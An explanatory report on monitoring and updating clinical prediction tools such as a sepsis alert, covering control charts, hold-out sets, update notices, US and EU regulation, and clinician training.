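Raising h from 4 to 6 would mean about three more missed patients before the hospital noticed this fault, but staff would investigate far fewer false alarms. A hospital might prefer the lower limit if an investigation takes an afternoon, and the higher one if it takes several people a full week.

The expected number of missed cases should also reflect how many septic patients there are. In a winter week with 15 septic patients instead of 10, an unchanged alert misses an average of three. If the hospital still expects two, a busy winter will look like a fault in the alert. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest predicting each result from known influences such as the season, and charting only the difference between the predicted and actual results.

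### After an alarm

An alarm means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the hospital still has to find the cause. Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend a fishbone diagram, a standard quality-improvement method that sorts possible causes into branches such as patients, equipment and treatment. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks: whether the tool's version or threshold changed, whether any inputs are missing or in new units, and whether the definition of sepsis has changed. Then the hospital can look for changes in its patients and their treatment.

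Retraining a model too early can make a fault permanent. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a laboratory code that disappears from the data feed. A model that retrained automatically might learn to make predictions from the missing values, when the team should have repaired the feed.

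Sometimes the hospital has to switch the tool off. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions, without giving details, a widely used sepsis alert that had to be deactivated during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a different mix of patients.

The hospital knows about many changes in advance, so it can avoid some surprises. Feng, Phillips and colleagues advise the monitoring team to subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, so that it hears about new treatment policies before they affect the charts. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* similarly recommends combining preventive and preemptive work with responses to existing problems.

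### When the outcome comes late or not at all

The CUSUM example assumes that the hospital knows each week's missed cases at the end of that week. If confirming a diagnosis takes three weeks, the alarm comes in week 13 instead of week 10. For a model that predicts death within a year, every result is at least a year old.

One remedy is to use an outcome that arrives sooner. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. The two outcomes need not match perfectly, because the early one only has to prompt an investigation. But Dolin and colleagues warn that a substitute outcome can become less reliable over time.

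If nobody records the outcome routinely, clinicians can review a sample of charts. A random sample is inefficient when the outcome is rare. Of the 8,650 patients a year who do not set off the sepsis alert, 100 have sepsis, so a clinician who reads 200 of their charts at random will find about two missed cases. She would find more by reading the charts of patients who had blood cultures and antibiotics, but she would miss patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. Dolin and colleagues point to research on *active labelling*, which selects the most informative cases to review while keeping the statistical test valid.

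A hospital can also monitor a tool without outcomes by looking for shifts in the data. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of over 143,000 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their method compares a model's outputs for new patients with those for earlier patients. It detected shifts during the pandemic and after laboratories adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The model's accuracy also fell measurably in some groups of patients when doctors ordered fewer of certain blood tests. This suggests that monitoring without outcomes can give a useful early warning. But the researchers needed outcomes to tell which shifts did harm, and a hospital using the method would too.

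### Two years of monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Faust and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring in practice. Since 2018, the Mayo Clinic has used a model called Control Tower to identify inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, who may need palliative care. It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. The data science team spent six months building a website to monitor the model and had used the site for two years by July 2023.

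Four people took monthly turns. They checked the site every Monday and Thursday, which took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong. The site compared the past two weeks with the training data and showed:

- the distribution of the model's predicted probabilities;
- the distribution of each input and its share of missing values, with the inputs ranked by their importance to the model;
- the number of predictions per day, since a day with none suggests that something has broken.

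The site did not show whether the predictions were right. The team had meant to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Those data would have been an imperfect check. A patient may get a palliative care consultation because the model flagged them, which could make a wrong prediction look correct.

The monitoring did find a fault that clinicians might never have noticed. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests that the model did not recognise, so the tests seemed to be getting gradually rarer. The team linked the new code to the old input, so the model did not need retraining.

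This was the only shift in patient data among the 14 sample problems the paper lists. The others were technical, such as a server reboot the team hadn't been told about, an expired certificate, and a database that slowed down. A hospital with little money for monitoring might therefore start with simple checks that data are arriving and the program is running.

The team also agreed on four colour-coded notices for clinicians. Blue meant the tool was working normally, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant there was a possible problem, such as day-old scores, and clinicians could decide whether to use the tool. Red meant they had to stop using it until the team had fixed it.

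The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues consider functionally small. That may be wrong if they mean percentage points, because the rise over two years would be 3.7 points, which seems considerable for a model whose predictions are mostly close to zero. If they mean a relative increase, the two-year rise is less than 4% of the original value and probably unimportant. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients' needs had risen too.

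The account comes from the team that built the model and covers only one tool. It is still useful evidence that a small group can keep up regular checks alongside other work, but it does not show that Control Tower stayed accurate.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A tool that works can look as if it is failing. Suppose it correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk of sepsis. If early treatment then halves the number who develop it, the prediction will look twice as high as it should be. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that the more effective a tool is, the faster its performance will appear to decline. Because treatment changes the outcomes recorded for these patients, their records can also distort retraining, as explained in the section on updates.

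The hospital could look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not changed. But most of them have low scores, so measures such as AUC would describe an unusual group. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), some of whom work for the FDA, propose comparing outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They show that this is valid under either of two conditions.

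One condition is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to their underlying risk. This is unlikely if one of them looks much sicker to the doctor. The researchers therefore allow the decision to depend on further information, as long as the hospital has recorded it and includes it in the comparison.

Under the alternative condition, doctors can use unrecorded information to decide whom to treat, provided that its effect stays the same. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have a 20% risk of sepsis without treatment. Doctors recognise and treat the sickest of them, so only 14% of the untreated patients develop sepsis, which is six percentage points below the true risk. If the observed figure later rises to 19% and doctors still select patients in the same way, the true risk is still six points higher, at 25%. The hospital can measure the change correctly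 without knowing the true level.

The researchers built a CUSUM chart on this principle, with limits that change as the mix of untreated patients changes. A computer repeatedly simulates the outcomes expected for the patients who actually arrived if nothing had changed. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these simulated charts would give an alarm. In tests, the false alarm rate was too high when the hospital had little baseline data, but came close to the intended 10% as the data increased.

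Other simulations tested how clinicians' trust in the model affects the chart. When nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% received treatment, the chart took much longer to detect a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained in the data. The chart was also less likely to detect a fault if doctors began selecting patients differently just as the model got worse, and in the worst case the chance of detection fell by 30%. Doctors could change their selection in this way on a real ward, because those who suspect a fault may start to rely more on their own judgement.

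The researchers also applied the chart to real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart gave an alarm for a locked version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Withholding predictions from some patients

The most direct solution is to calculate a score for every patient but hide it from clinicians for a randomly chosen group, called a *hold-out set*. Clinicians treat this group as they would without the tool, so the patients' outcomes show what would have happened without it. One objection is that some patients lose a warning that might have helped them.

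*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concedes that the practice "appears ethically tenuous" in medicine but argues that hospitals should consider it, mainly because there is often no viable alternative. According to the paper, patients who received a score and happened to go untreated are not a sufficient substitute. This need not contradict Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, because a chart only has to detect a change in risk, while a new model has to estimate the risk itself.

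Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose the patients:

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of individuals | Represents all patients | Patients have not consented |
| Random selection of whole hospitals or areas | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the places chosen may be untypical |
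| Volunteers | Patients consent and can withdraw | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated model may be less accurate |

If a hospital asked patients for consent to join a hold-out set, those who agreed would probably not be typical. A model updated with their data could be less accurate and harm people who never took part. Chislett and colleagues conclude that every option violates at least one ethical principle, whether the hospital doesn't update the model, updates it without a hold-out set or updates it with one. The hospital therefore has to weigh the risks of each.

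Chislett and colleagues apply this to two tools. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors treat its score as one piece of information among many, and harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow to appear, so a hold-out set might be justifiable. The Epic Sepsis Model is used for patients already in hospital who may need treatment within minutes. They consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

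Another argument against a hold-out set for the invented sepsis alert is that staff would miss many correct warnings while the hospital gained only a rough estimate of the alert's sensitivity. If the hospital withheld alerts for 10% of patients, about 50 of those patients would have sepsis each year, and staff would miss about 40 correct warnings. A year's data would give the alert's sensitivity to within about 11 percentage points either way.

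The ethical argument is weaker if nobody knows whether the alert helps. Chislett and colleagues assume that an accurate score benefits patients, but accept that there may be genuine uncertainty when a tool is first introduced. A hospital can use that period to run a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which wards or clinics start using the tool at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers in Wales used this design for a tool that predicts emergency admissions. Few hospitals can introduce a tool everywhere on the same day, so some patients would have to wait anyway.

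### Small groups and many charts

In the previous section, a new version of the sepsis alert stopped working for patients on dialysis, about ten of whom develop sepsis each year. A separate CUSUM chart for these patients could detect this. With one entry per septic patient, 0.2 expected misses, k = 0.3 and h = 2, S rises by 0.5 for each miss and falls by 0.5 for each correct alert. Five misses in a row would trigger an alarm after about six months. But if sensitivity only fell from 80% to 60%, the alarm would come after an average of 74 patients, or more than seven years. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their data could detect this smaller drop in about nine months.

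A hospital may not know in advance which groups to watch. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching the data for the group in which performance has fallen most, with a minimum size to exclude tiny groups. They consider this problem unsolved. One difficulty is that some group will always look worst, even if only by chance, so the hospital should check the finding on new patients before acting on it.

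False alarms become more frequent as a hospital runs more charts. A CUSUM with h = 4 gives a false alarm about every 47 weeks, so twenty independent charts like it would give one every two to three weeks. At the Mayo Clinic, the site marked an input red if a test for drift gave a p-value below 0.05. If each of the 126 inputs was tested once, about six would be red by chance even if nothing had changed. Ranking inputs by importance helped the team decide which to investigate.

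Raising every limit would reduce false alarms but delay real alarms. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. If a hospital accepts a rate of 10%, about nine in ten alarms should be real, however many charts it runs. The hospital could also reserve sensitive limits for the few measures that matter most to patients, such as missed sepsis.

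### Monitoring language models

These methods suit programs that produce a number or an alert. A draft discharge summary can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no later event that proves it wrong. Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their proposal because they consider monitoring unsolved even for predictive models. IHI considers best practice for generative AI unsettled.

The most direct method is for clinicians to compare a sample of draft summaries with the patients' records. They can judge whether an omission matters, which is difficult to automate. But they need a large sample to find rare errors. If reviewers find no serious error in 100 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 summaries a year in a hospital that writes 10,000. Reviewers may also overlook errors in fluent text. Hospitals can also measure how much clinicians edit the drafts, but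 less editing could mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians are reading them less carefully.

A hospital can also run the same test cases at regular intervals. This can detect changes. On the radiology examination, for example, GPT-4 changed a quarter of its answers, and Guan and colleagues cite a broader evaluation in which it became worse at following instructions over time. The hospital should run each case several times at each interval to distinguish a change in the model from its normal variation. It should also use cases that resemble its own work, since an examination score is weak evidence of the quality of discharge summaries.

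*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor these models by capability instead of by task. A sepsis model learned from a particular group of patients, and its performance falls as patients become less like them, but a general language model had no such group. One model may also perform dozens of tasks, too many to monitor separately. The paper therefore proposes combining results from all tasks that use the same capability, such as summarising or translating.

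A hospital might use a model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. The hospital might find a few omissions in each task, but it would have to combine the results to see that the model leaves things out when the input is too long.

Combining results across tasks could make a real change easier to detect. As an invented example, suppose reviewers check 100 drafts a month for each of three tasks and normally find two per task with an omission. One month they find five per task. For a single task, five or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence of a change. For all three together, 15 or more when six are expected would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

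Combining results across tasks can also hide a fault in one of them. If omissions rise to five in discharge summaries and stay at two in each of the other two tasks, the total is nine. A total of nine or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the combined figure looks less suspicious than the figure for discharge summaries alone. It would therefore help hospitals to keep the results for each task as well. Kellogg and colleagues themselves recommend separate monitoring for very high-risk uses.

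One proposal for keeping the work manageable is to have a second language model check the drafts frequently and pass suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Clinicians would have to test the second model periodically, because it can make mistakes and its supplier may update it. They would also have to read some of the drafts it approved to find out what it misses.

The case for capability-based monitoring is plausible, but Kellogg and colleagues only propose it and report no results from a hospital that has tried it. There is better evidence that repeated tests can detect that a model has changed. The researchers would still use clinician review as the standard for checking automated methods.

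## What do clinicians need to be told about an update?

Monitoring detects a change after it has begun to affect patients. But someone knows about an update in advance, so the hospital can tell its staff before it goes live.

In the invented sepsis alert example, a good notice could help staff find 16 more septic patients a year. Version 2 lowered the number found from 450 to 444 because staff did not know which patients it had started to miss. If they had watched those patients as closely as the others, the number would have risen to 460.

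### What belongs in the notice

A nurse should be able to read the notice once, before a shift, and then work safely with the new version. For that she needs:

- the name of the tool, the version number and the time it goes live;
- what changed and why;
- how the old and new versions performed on the same local patients;
- any group of patients for whom the new version is worse;
- whether to expect more alerts or fewer;
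- what to do differently;
- whom to call.

The comparison has to use the same patients for both versions, as in the Fibresolve test. Staff also need to know how many alerts to expect, so that they can tell an intended change, such as a doubling of alerts, from a fault.

A vendor might prefer to announce only that accuracy has improved. Because sepsis is uncommon, accuracy mostly reflects the patients without it who correctly triggered no alert. If version 2 gives the same 950 false alerts as version 1, it is right about 8,970 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, up from 8,950, and accuracy rises from 89.5% to 89.7%. A program that never sent an alert would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,500 patients without sepsis.

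Sensitivity is more informative, and it rises from 80% to 84%. It still does not tell a nurse which patients the new version misses. Suppose the hospital splits the results by whether the patient had an operation (these figures are invented too):

| | Patients with sepsis | Version 1 flags | Version 2 flags | Flagged by version 1, missed by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an operation | 90 | 72 (80%) | 50 (56%) | 28 |
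| All others | 410 | 328 (80%) | 370 (90%) | 12 |
| Total | 500 | 400 (80%) | 420 (84%) | 40 |

Compatibility is the share of cases version 1 got right that version 2 also gets right. It is 0.90 among all septic patients but only 0.61 among those who had an operation. A fast heart rate and a fever are common after surgery even without an infection, so retraining may have reduced the weight the program gives these signs.

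The surgical result is unlikely to be due to chance. Version 2 lost 28 surgical patients and gained 6. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this bad would occur about 1 time in 10,000.

### A specimen notice for version 2

A hospital might reasonably refuse this update, or ask the vendor to keep version 1 running on the surgical wards. Suppose instead that the surgical team accepts version 2 on condition that nurses screen their patients for sepsis once a shift. The notice could then read:

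> Version 2 of the sepsis alert replaces version 1 at 07:00 on Tuesday 2 March 2027. Staff on surgical wards should not rely on the alert to find sepsis after an operation, because version 2 misses more of these cases than version 1 did. They should screen every patient who has had an operation once a shift with the usual checklist. Other wards should carry on as before. The vendor retrained the program on newer records so that it would catch more sepsis. Of the 500 patients with sepsis in this hospital last year, version 1 flagged 400 and version 2 flags 420. Of the 90 who had sepsis after an operation, version 1 flagged 72 and version 2 flags 50. Version 2 misses 40 patients whom version 1 flagged, 28 of them after an operation. There will still be about four alerts a day across the hospital, and about three in ten will still be correct. Staff can call extension 4410 at any hour if an alert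 looks wrong or a patient with sepsis did not have one.

The notice puts the instruction first, because many people will stop reading after a few lines. It also gives compatibility as a number of patients, since few nurses would know what to do with a score of 0.90.

Only 28 of the 40 newly missed patients belong to a group that the notice can name. If staff find half of those 28 but still only one in ten of the other 12, the program and staff together find about 455 septic patients a year, five more than before the update. A notice that covers only part of the problem can therefore be enough.

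### What vendors have to disclose

The hospital can write such a notice only if the vendor supplies the new version early enough for the hospital to test it, or shares detailed results from its own tests. US rules require less than this and are about to require even less.

The FDA's guidance is the main source for devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and it covers AI devices from all three of the agency's main premarket routes. It recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. It also recommends that, after a change, manufacturers add a summary of the change and of current performance to the labelling, and explain how users will be told about it, for example through a version history. The recommendations do not include a comparison on the hospital's own patients.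 Of the 43 devices with a PCCP that Dabek and colleagues examined, about 11 had public records that included no plan for notifying users.

Labels for clinical models began as a hospital proposal in 2020, when Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University suggested a one-page "Model Facts" label, laid out rather like the panel on a packet of food. Their example, for a sepsis model, listed the version, the date of the last update, what the model did, how well it had performed, and warnings to clinicians about unsuitable uses.

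A similar idea entered US regulation in January 2024 with HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in one of Medicare's payment programmes, so the rule reached most of them. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, these included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, performance, and arrangements for maintenance and monitoring.

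According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from a health-technology association, the label had to be in plain language, and users could reach it by direct display, by clicking through or by following a link. It included release and revision dates, carried over from older rules on decision support. Clinicians had to look for the label, and they could learn a good deal from it about the version in use, but it did not have to compare that version with the previous one.

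In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove the requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal known as HTI-5, gives several reasons:

- Vendors of record software had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information.
- ASTP/ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened even one source attribute.
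- The office had once estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years, and it saw no sign of this.
- The rule applied to makers of certified record software but not to many other companies selling similar tools.

The last point is a fair complaint, but the evidence on use is weaker than it sounds. The vendors' letter dates from April 2025, less than four months after the requirement took effect, and it came from the companies that had to do the work. ASTP/ONC cites no study that looked for use and found none. Bedside use may also be the wrong test. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) gives a "limited set of identified users" the power to activate tools, and Healthcare Dive, reporting on HTI-1, describes a similarly limited group as the audience for the information. If one pharmacist or data scientist reads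 a label and rejects a bad tool, the label has worked even if no nurse ever opens it, though nobody seems to have shown that this has happened either.

The American Hospital Association asked the office to keep the label requirement unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician commenters objected that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI tools themselves.

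ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, dropped more than half of the removals proposed elsewhere in the programme but went ahead with this one. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, vendors' duties to supply source attributes, let users see and modify them, and manage the risks of predictive tools end on 28 December 2026. Vendors may keep their labels, and their obligations under contracts, device law and nondiscrimination law continue. ONC has suggested that it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether new disclosure duties would follow.

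Until then, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the contract. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements for this reason, and reports that commenters fear vendors will sell removed functions back as premium features. ONC answered that customers were probably already paying for these functions and might now see the price separately. A hospital might also negotiate advance access to each new version and permission to run it on local records, which would be more useful than the old label.

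### From silent running to full release

With that access, the hospital can introduce an update in steps and stop if something goes wrong. This table shows invented limits for version 2 of the sepsis alert.

| Step | What clinicians do | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running for two weeks | Work with version 1 as usual | Version 2 gives more than 75 alerts when 53 are expected, or no score for more than 1% of patients |
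| Comparison of versions | Review patients on whom the versions disagree | Sensitivity falls by more than 10 points in any group, unless that group's clinicians agree on a safeguard |
| Limited release on two wards for four weeks | Use version 2 and report late, odd or missing alerts | A late or missing alert contributes to harm, or staff do not know about the change |
| Full release | Read the notice, use version 2 and keep reporting | A serious report, or an alarm on the control chart that the hospital cannot explain |

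*Silent running* means using the new version on live data without showing its output to clinicians. It mainly tests whether the program works with the hospital's real data feed. The two UK breast-screening services that ran Google's program this way found, before any woman's care depended on it, that its threshold was out of date.

Two weeks would include only about 19 patients with sepsis, and version 2 would newly miss one or two of them. That is far too few to compare the two versions' accuracy, so the hospital also has to run version 2 on last year's stored inputs.

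About once a week, somebody watching the silent scores live would see version 2 flag a septic patient whom version 1 had missed, and doing nothing would be hard to defend. The hospital can agree beforehand that the observer will call the ward, which slightly distorts the test, or it can look at the scores only after the patients have gone home.

The comparison on old records has two weaknesses. If the vendor trained version 2 on this hospital's data, the results will look too good. Version 1's alerts have also affected the records, because early treatment protected some of the patients version 1 flagged. If version 2 would not have flagged such a patient, the comparison wrongly counts this as a success. Clinicians can catch some of these cases by reading the charts. In the invented example, the versions disagree on 100 septic patients a year. Reading those charts at 15 minutes each would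 take 25 hours, and reviewing disagreements among patients recorded as free of sepsis would take more time.

Clinicians also have the most influence at this step. A data team can report that version 2 catches 42 more patients on other wards and 22 fewer after operations. The people who treat those patients should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable and whether screening once a shift makes up for it.

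In the *limited release*, clinicians see version 2 for the first time. Two wards that admit 1,000 patients a year would have about four patients with sepsis in four weeks, and ten or eleven alerts, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The hospital can still find out whether alerts arrive in time, whether the nurses understand them and whether the extra screening gets done on a busy night. One of the two wards should be surgical, because the safeguard has to work there. Patients and nurses move between wards, so the screen should show which version produced each alert.

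The best time for the *full release* is a weekday morning, when the people who understand the program are at work. The monitoring team has to adjust its control chart the same day, because version 2 should miss about 1.5 septic patients a week (80 a year), where version 1 missed almost two. If the expected rate on the chart is left at two, version 2 could become as bad as version 1 without setting off an alarm.

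### Going back to version 1

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. The hospital needs a working copy of that version and a named person on every shift who can order the switch without waiting for a committee. If data formats have changed since the update, somebody also has to check that the previous version can read the new formats.

A rollback is also an update, so staff need a notice about it. Suppose the hospital goes back to version 1 after a year, when staff have become used to version 2. Version 1 flags 360 of the 420 patients that version 2 flags, so the compatibility of the rollback is 0.86, lower than the 0.90 of the original update. The surgical wards get their alerts back, but the other wards lose alerts they have come to expect for 54 patients a year.

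A hospital cannot always return to the old version after an update. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers may have withdrawn it, or the supplier of the underlying foundation model may have retired that model. The hospital can then only accept the new version or switch the tool off. Before agreeing to the update, it should therefore ask how long the old version will remain available, and the wards need to know how they would work without the tool.

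### Which changes deserve an interruption

A hypothetical hospital with 40 tools, each updated four times a year, would have 160 updates to announce, or about three a week. If every announcement looked equally urgent, staff would soon stop reading them, including the one about surgical patients.

A sensible rule is to interrupt clinicians only if they have to do something differently or would be misled if they weren't told. Everything else can go into a log that staff can search.

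| Change | Who hears about it, and how |
|---|---|
| The alert is off, or its scores are a day old | Everyone who uses it, at once and on the screen |
| Version 2 misses more sepsis after operations | Surgical staff, in person at handover and on the screen; others by ordinary message |
| A lower threshold raises alerts from 1,350 to 2,350 a year | All wards, at handover before the change |
| The supplier replaces the model that drafts discharge summaries | Doctors who sign the summaries, on the drafting screen |
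| The data team links a new laboratory code, and results stay the same | Log entry |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the help menu | Log entry |

For a gradual change, a banner in the tool itself has the advantage of reaching people as they use it, as in the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator. People stop noticing a banner that stays up for months, so it should come down after a few weeks.

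There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians read update notices. The dispute over HTI-5 concerned reference labels that users had to look up, so it does not settle the question, and a short message with an instruction may do better. Hospitals can count how many people open a message, but that count does not show whether they understood it.

A hospital could test its notices with little effort. A week after the release, someone could ask 20 randomly chosen surgical nurses which patients the sepsis alert now misses more often. If only half of all surgical nurses knew, 16 or more of the 20 would answer correctly less than 1% of the time, so a score of 16 would be good evidence that most surgical nurses know. If only six answer correctly, the hospital should assume the notice failed and tell the wards again in person.

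## What should clinicians be taught, and does the teaching work?

Under the notice for version 2 of the sepsis alert, surgical nurses must screen every patient who has had an operation. A nurse can do this without knowing anything about machine learning, but she needs to know more about the tool to recognise an unannounced fault. The people who decide whether to accept an update need to know even more. A single course would therefore be too long for most nurses and too shallow for the people who make those decisions.

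### What each role has to be able to do

| Role | What the person needs to know | A task that shows competence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who uses the tool | Its purpose and limits, the signs of failure, the version in use and how to report a problem | Recognise a missing alert and report it |
| The clinician in charge of the tool in a department | The same, and how to read a control chart, compare versions and judge an update | Decide from seven weeks of results whether an update works as promised |
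| A specialist in the central team | The statistics behind the charts and comparisons | Calculate how many patients a comparison needs |

Here is how the tasks might look for the sepsis alert (all the figures are invented).

A nurse can show competence by working through a single case. A man is feverish and confused two days after a bowel operation, his heart rate is 118, and there is no alert. She should screen him and call the doctor anyway, because version 2 often misses such patients. Afterwards she should report the missing alert, with the patient's details, the time and the version number. She fails if she takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, or if she does everything right for the patient but doesn't report the missing alert.

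The departmental lead gets the number of septic patients that version 2 missed in each of its first seven weeks: 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 3. The control chart is still set for version 1, which was expected to miss two a week. With the usual allowance of 0.5, the chart subtracts 2.5 from each week's number and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. After seven weeks the total is 2.0, below the alarm limit of 4. But version 2 should miss only about 1.5 a week. If the lead corrects the setting, the chart subtracts 2.0 each week, the total reaches 5.0 and the alarm goes off.

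The lead then has to judge the update. Version 2 should have missed about 11 patients in seven weeks, but it missed 19. If it were working as promised, it would miss that many or more only about 1.5% of the time, so it is probably doing worse than promised. It is less clear that it is doing worse than version 1, which would have missed 13 or 14 on average, and 19 or more about 9% of the time. A good answer would be to ask the central team to run version 1 on the same patients' stored data before anyone demands a rollback.

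The specialist's task concerns version 3. The hospital wants to be reasonably sure that its sensitivity is no more than five percentage points below version 2's, and plans to run both on the same septic patients. Suppose the two versions are in fact equally sensitive but disagree on one septic patient in five, as versions 1 and 2 did. For an 80% chance of passing the test, with the usual 95% confidence interval, the hospital needs

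n = 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 630 septic patients

That is about 15 months' worth. A vendor's test of the versions on 100 septic patients would have a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way, so the specialist should not accept it as proof.

### Drift and updates in the published frameworks

In an opinion article on training in the UK, Misra (2024) complained of a lack of clear and authoritative answers about who needs to learn what. Many competency frameworks have attempted an answer. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical competency in the age of AI* summarises a white paper that reviewed 445 studies and 23 such frameworks, including one from England's health service. The white paper argues that there is a structural gap in how these frameworks prepare clinicians.

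Frameworks for clinicians tend to concentrate on general skills. *Training and Workforce Development*, a chapter of an online guide, compares four from 2024:

- The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) emphasises foundational literacy, ethics and collaborative practice for students, residents and teachers.
- The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) emphasises critical appraisal, safe use and documentation for all clinical staff.
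- AMIA's separate roadmap for informatics specialists covers technical deployment, governance and regulatory compliance.
- The World Health Organization's guidance for institutions emphasises human oversight, transparency and reskilling.

Drift, updates and monitoring are not among these headline topics. The full documents may cover them in passing, and governance presumably includes some monitoring, but governance falls to the specialists. A nurse whose course followed the list for clinical staff could learn to appraise a tool critically without learning that it might change after deployment. A later framework from an AAMC programme covers 12 domains, but it is meant for people who run medical education.

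*From Agents to Governance*, published in January 2026, comes closer to dividing teaching by role. It has three tiers for clinicians who work with language models: safe use, evaluation, and governance and leadership. The lowest tier begins with how to write a good prompt, which is useful for a drafting tool, but nurses don't write prompts for a sepsis alert. Leaving all teaching about algorithm changes to the higher tiers would also be a mistake, because the staff in the lowest tier are the ones at the bedside when an alert fails to fire.

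Some of the most practical advice is in reviews of single specialties. *Artificial intelligence in the biomechanics of knee osteoarthritis* recommends teaching staff how a model commonly fails, which patients it has not been tested on, and how to report suspected errors and performance drift. It leaves maintaining software versions to the institution. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that clinicians be able to detect implausible outputs, recognise patients unlike those the system was built for, and report incidents. It compares these skills with the competence needed to use ultrasound safely. Its list omits updates, although a program on a vendor's server changes much more often than an ultrasound machine.

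Misra points out that clinicians can learn to spot the signs of an error even if they cannot explain it, which should reassure people who teach busy staff. The nurse in the first task, for example, does not have to know why version 2 misses patients after operations.

Where clinicians are taught also matters. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026), the British government intends to have all NHS staff trained to use AI through reforms to medical curricula and training. A medical school can teach why tools change and the consequences of false alerts, but not the weaknesses of the version a student will use five years later. The hospital has to teach those and repeat the lesson after important updates.

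### The AI literacy duty in the European Union

In the EU, hospitals have a legal duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, though a weaker one than before. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required anyone who supplied or used an AI system at work to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI changed this on 27 July 2026 to a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and organisations need not guarantee any specific level in any individual (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

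The duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) both treat it as an obligation of means, so an organisation must make the effort but need not achieve a particular result. The measures must take account of what staff already know, the setting in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. They must also cover others who operate the system on the hospital's behalf, presumably including agency nurses. Article 4 applies to AI systems in general, so it covers letter-drafting tools as well as high-risk systems.

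According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. They still want AI literacy to be a strategic priority, whatever the legal obligations.

Hospitals have little official guidance on what to teach. The European Commission's guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certification, according to interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. The Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written for the article's old wording, does warn that asking staff to read a system's instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations.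 National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

A general half-hour online course might or might not satisfy Article 4, because the measures it requires must suit the setting. But Article 4 does not require a hospital to check whether its nurses can recognise a faulty alert.

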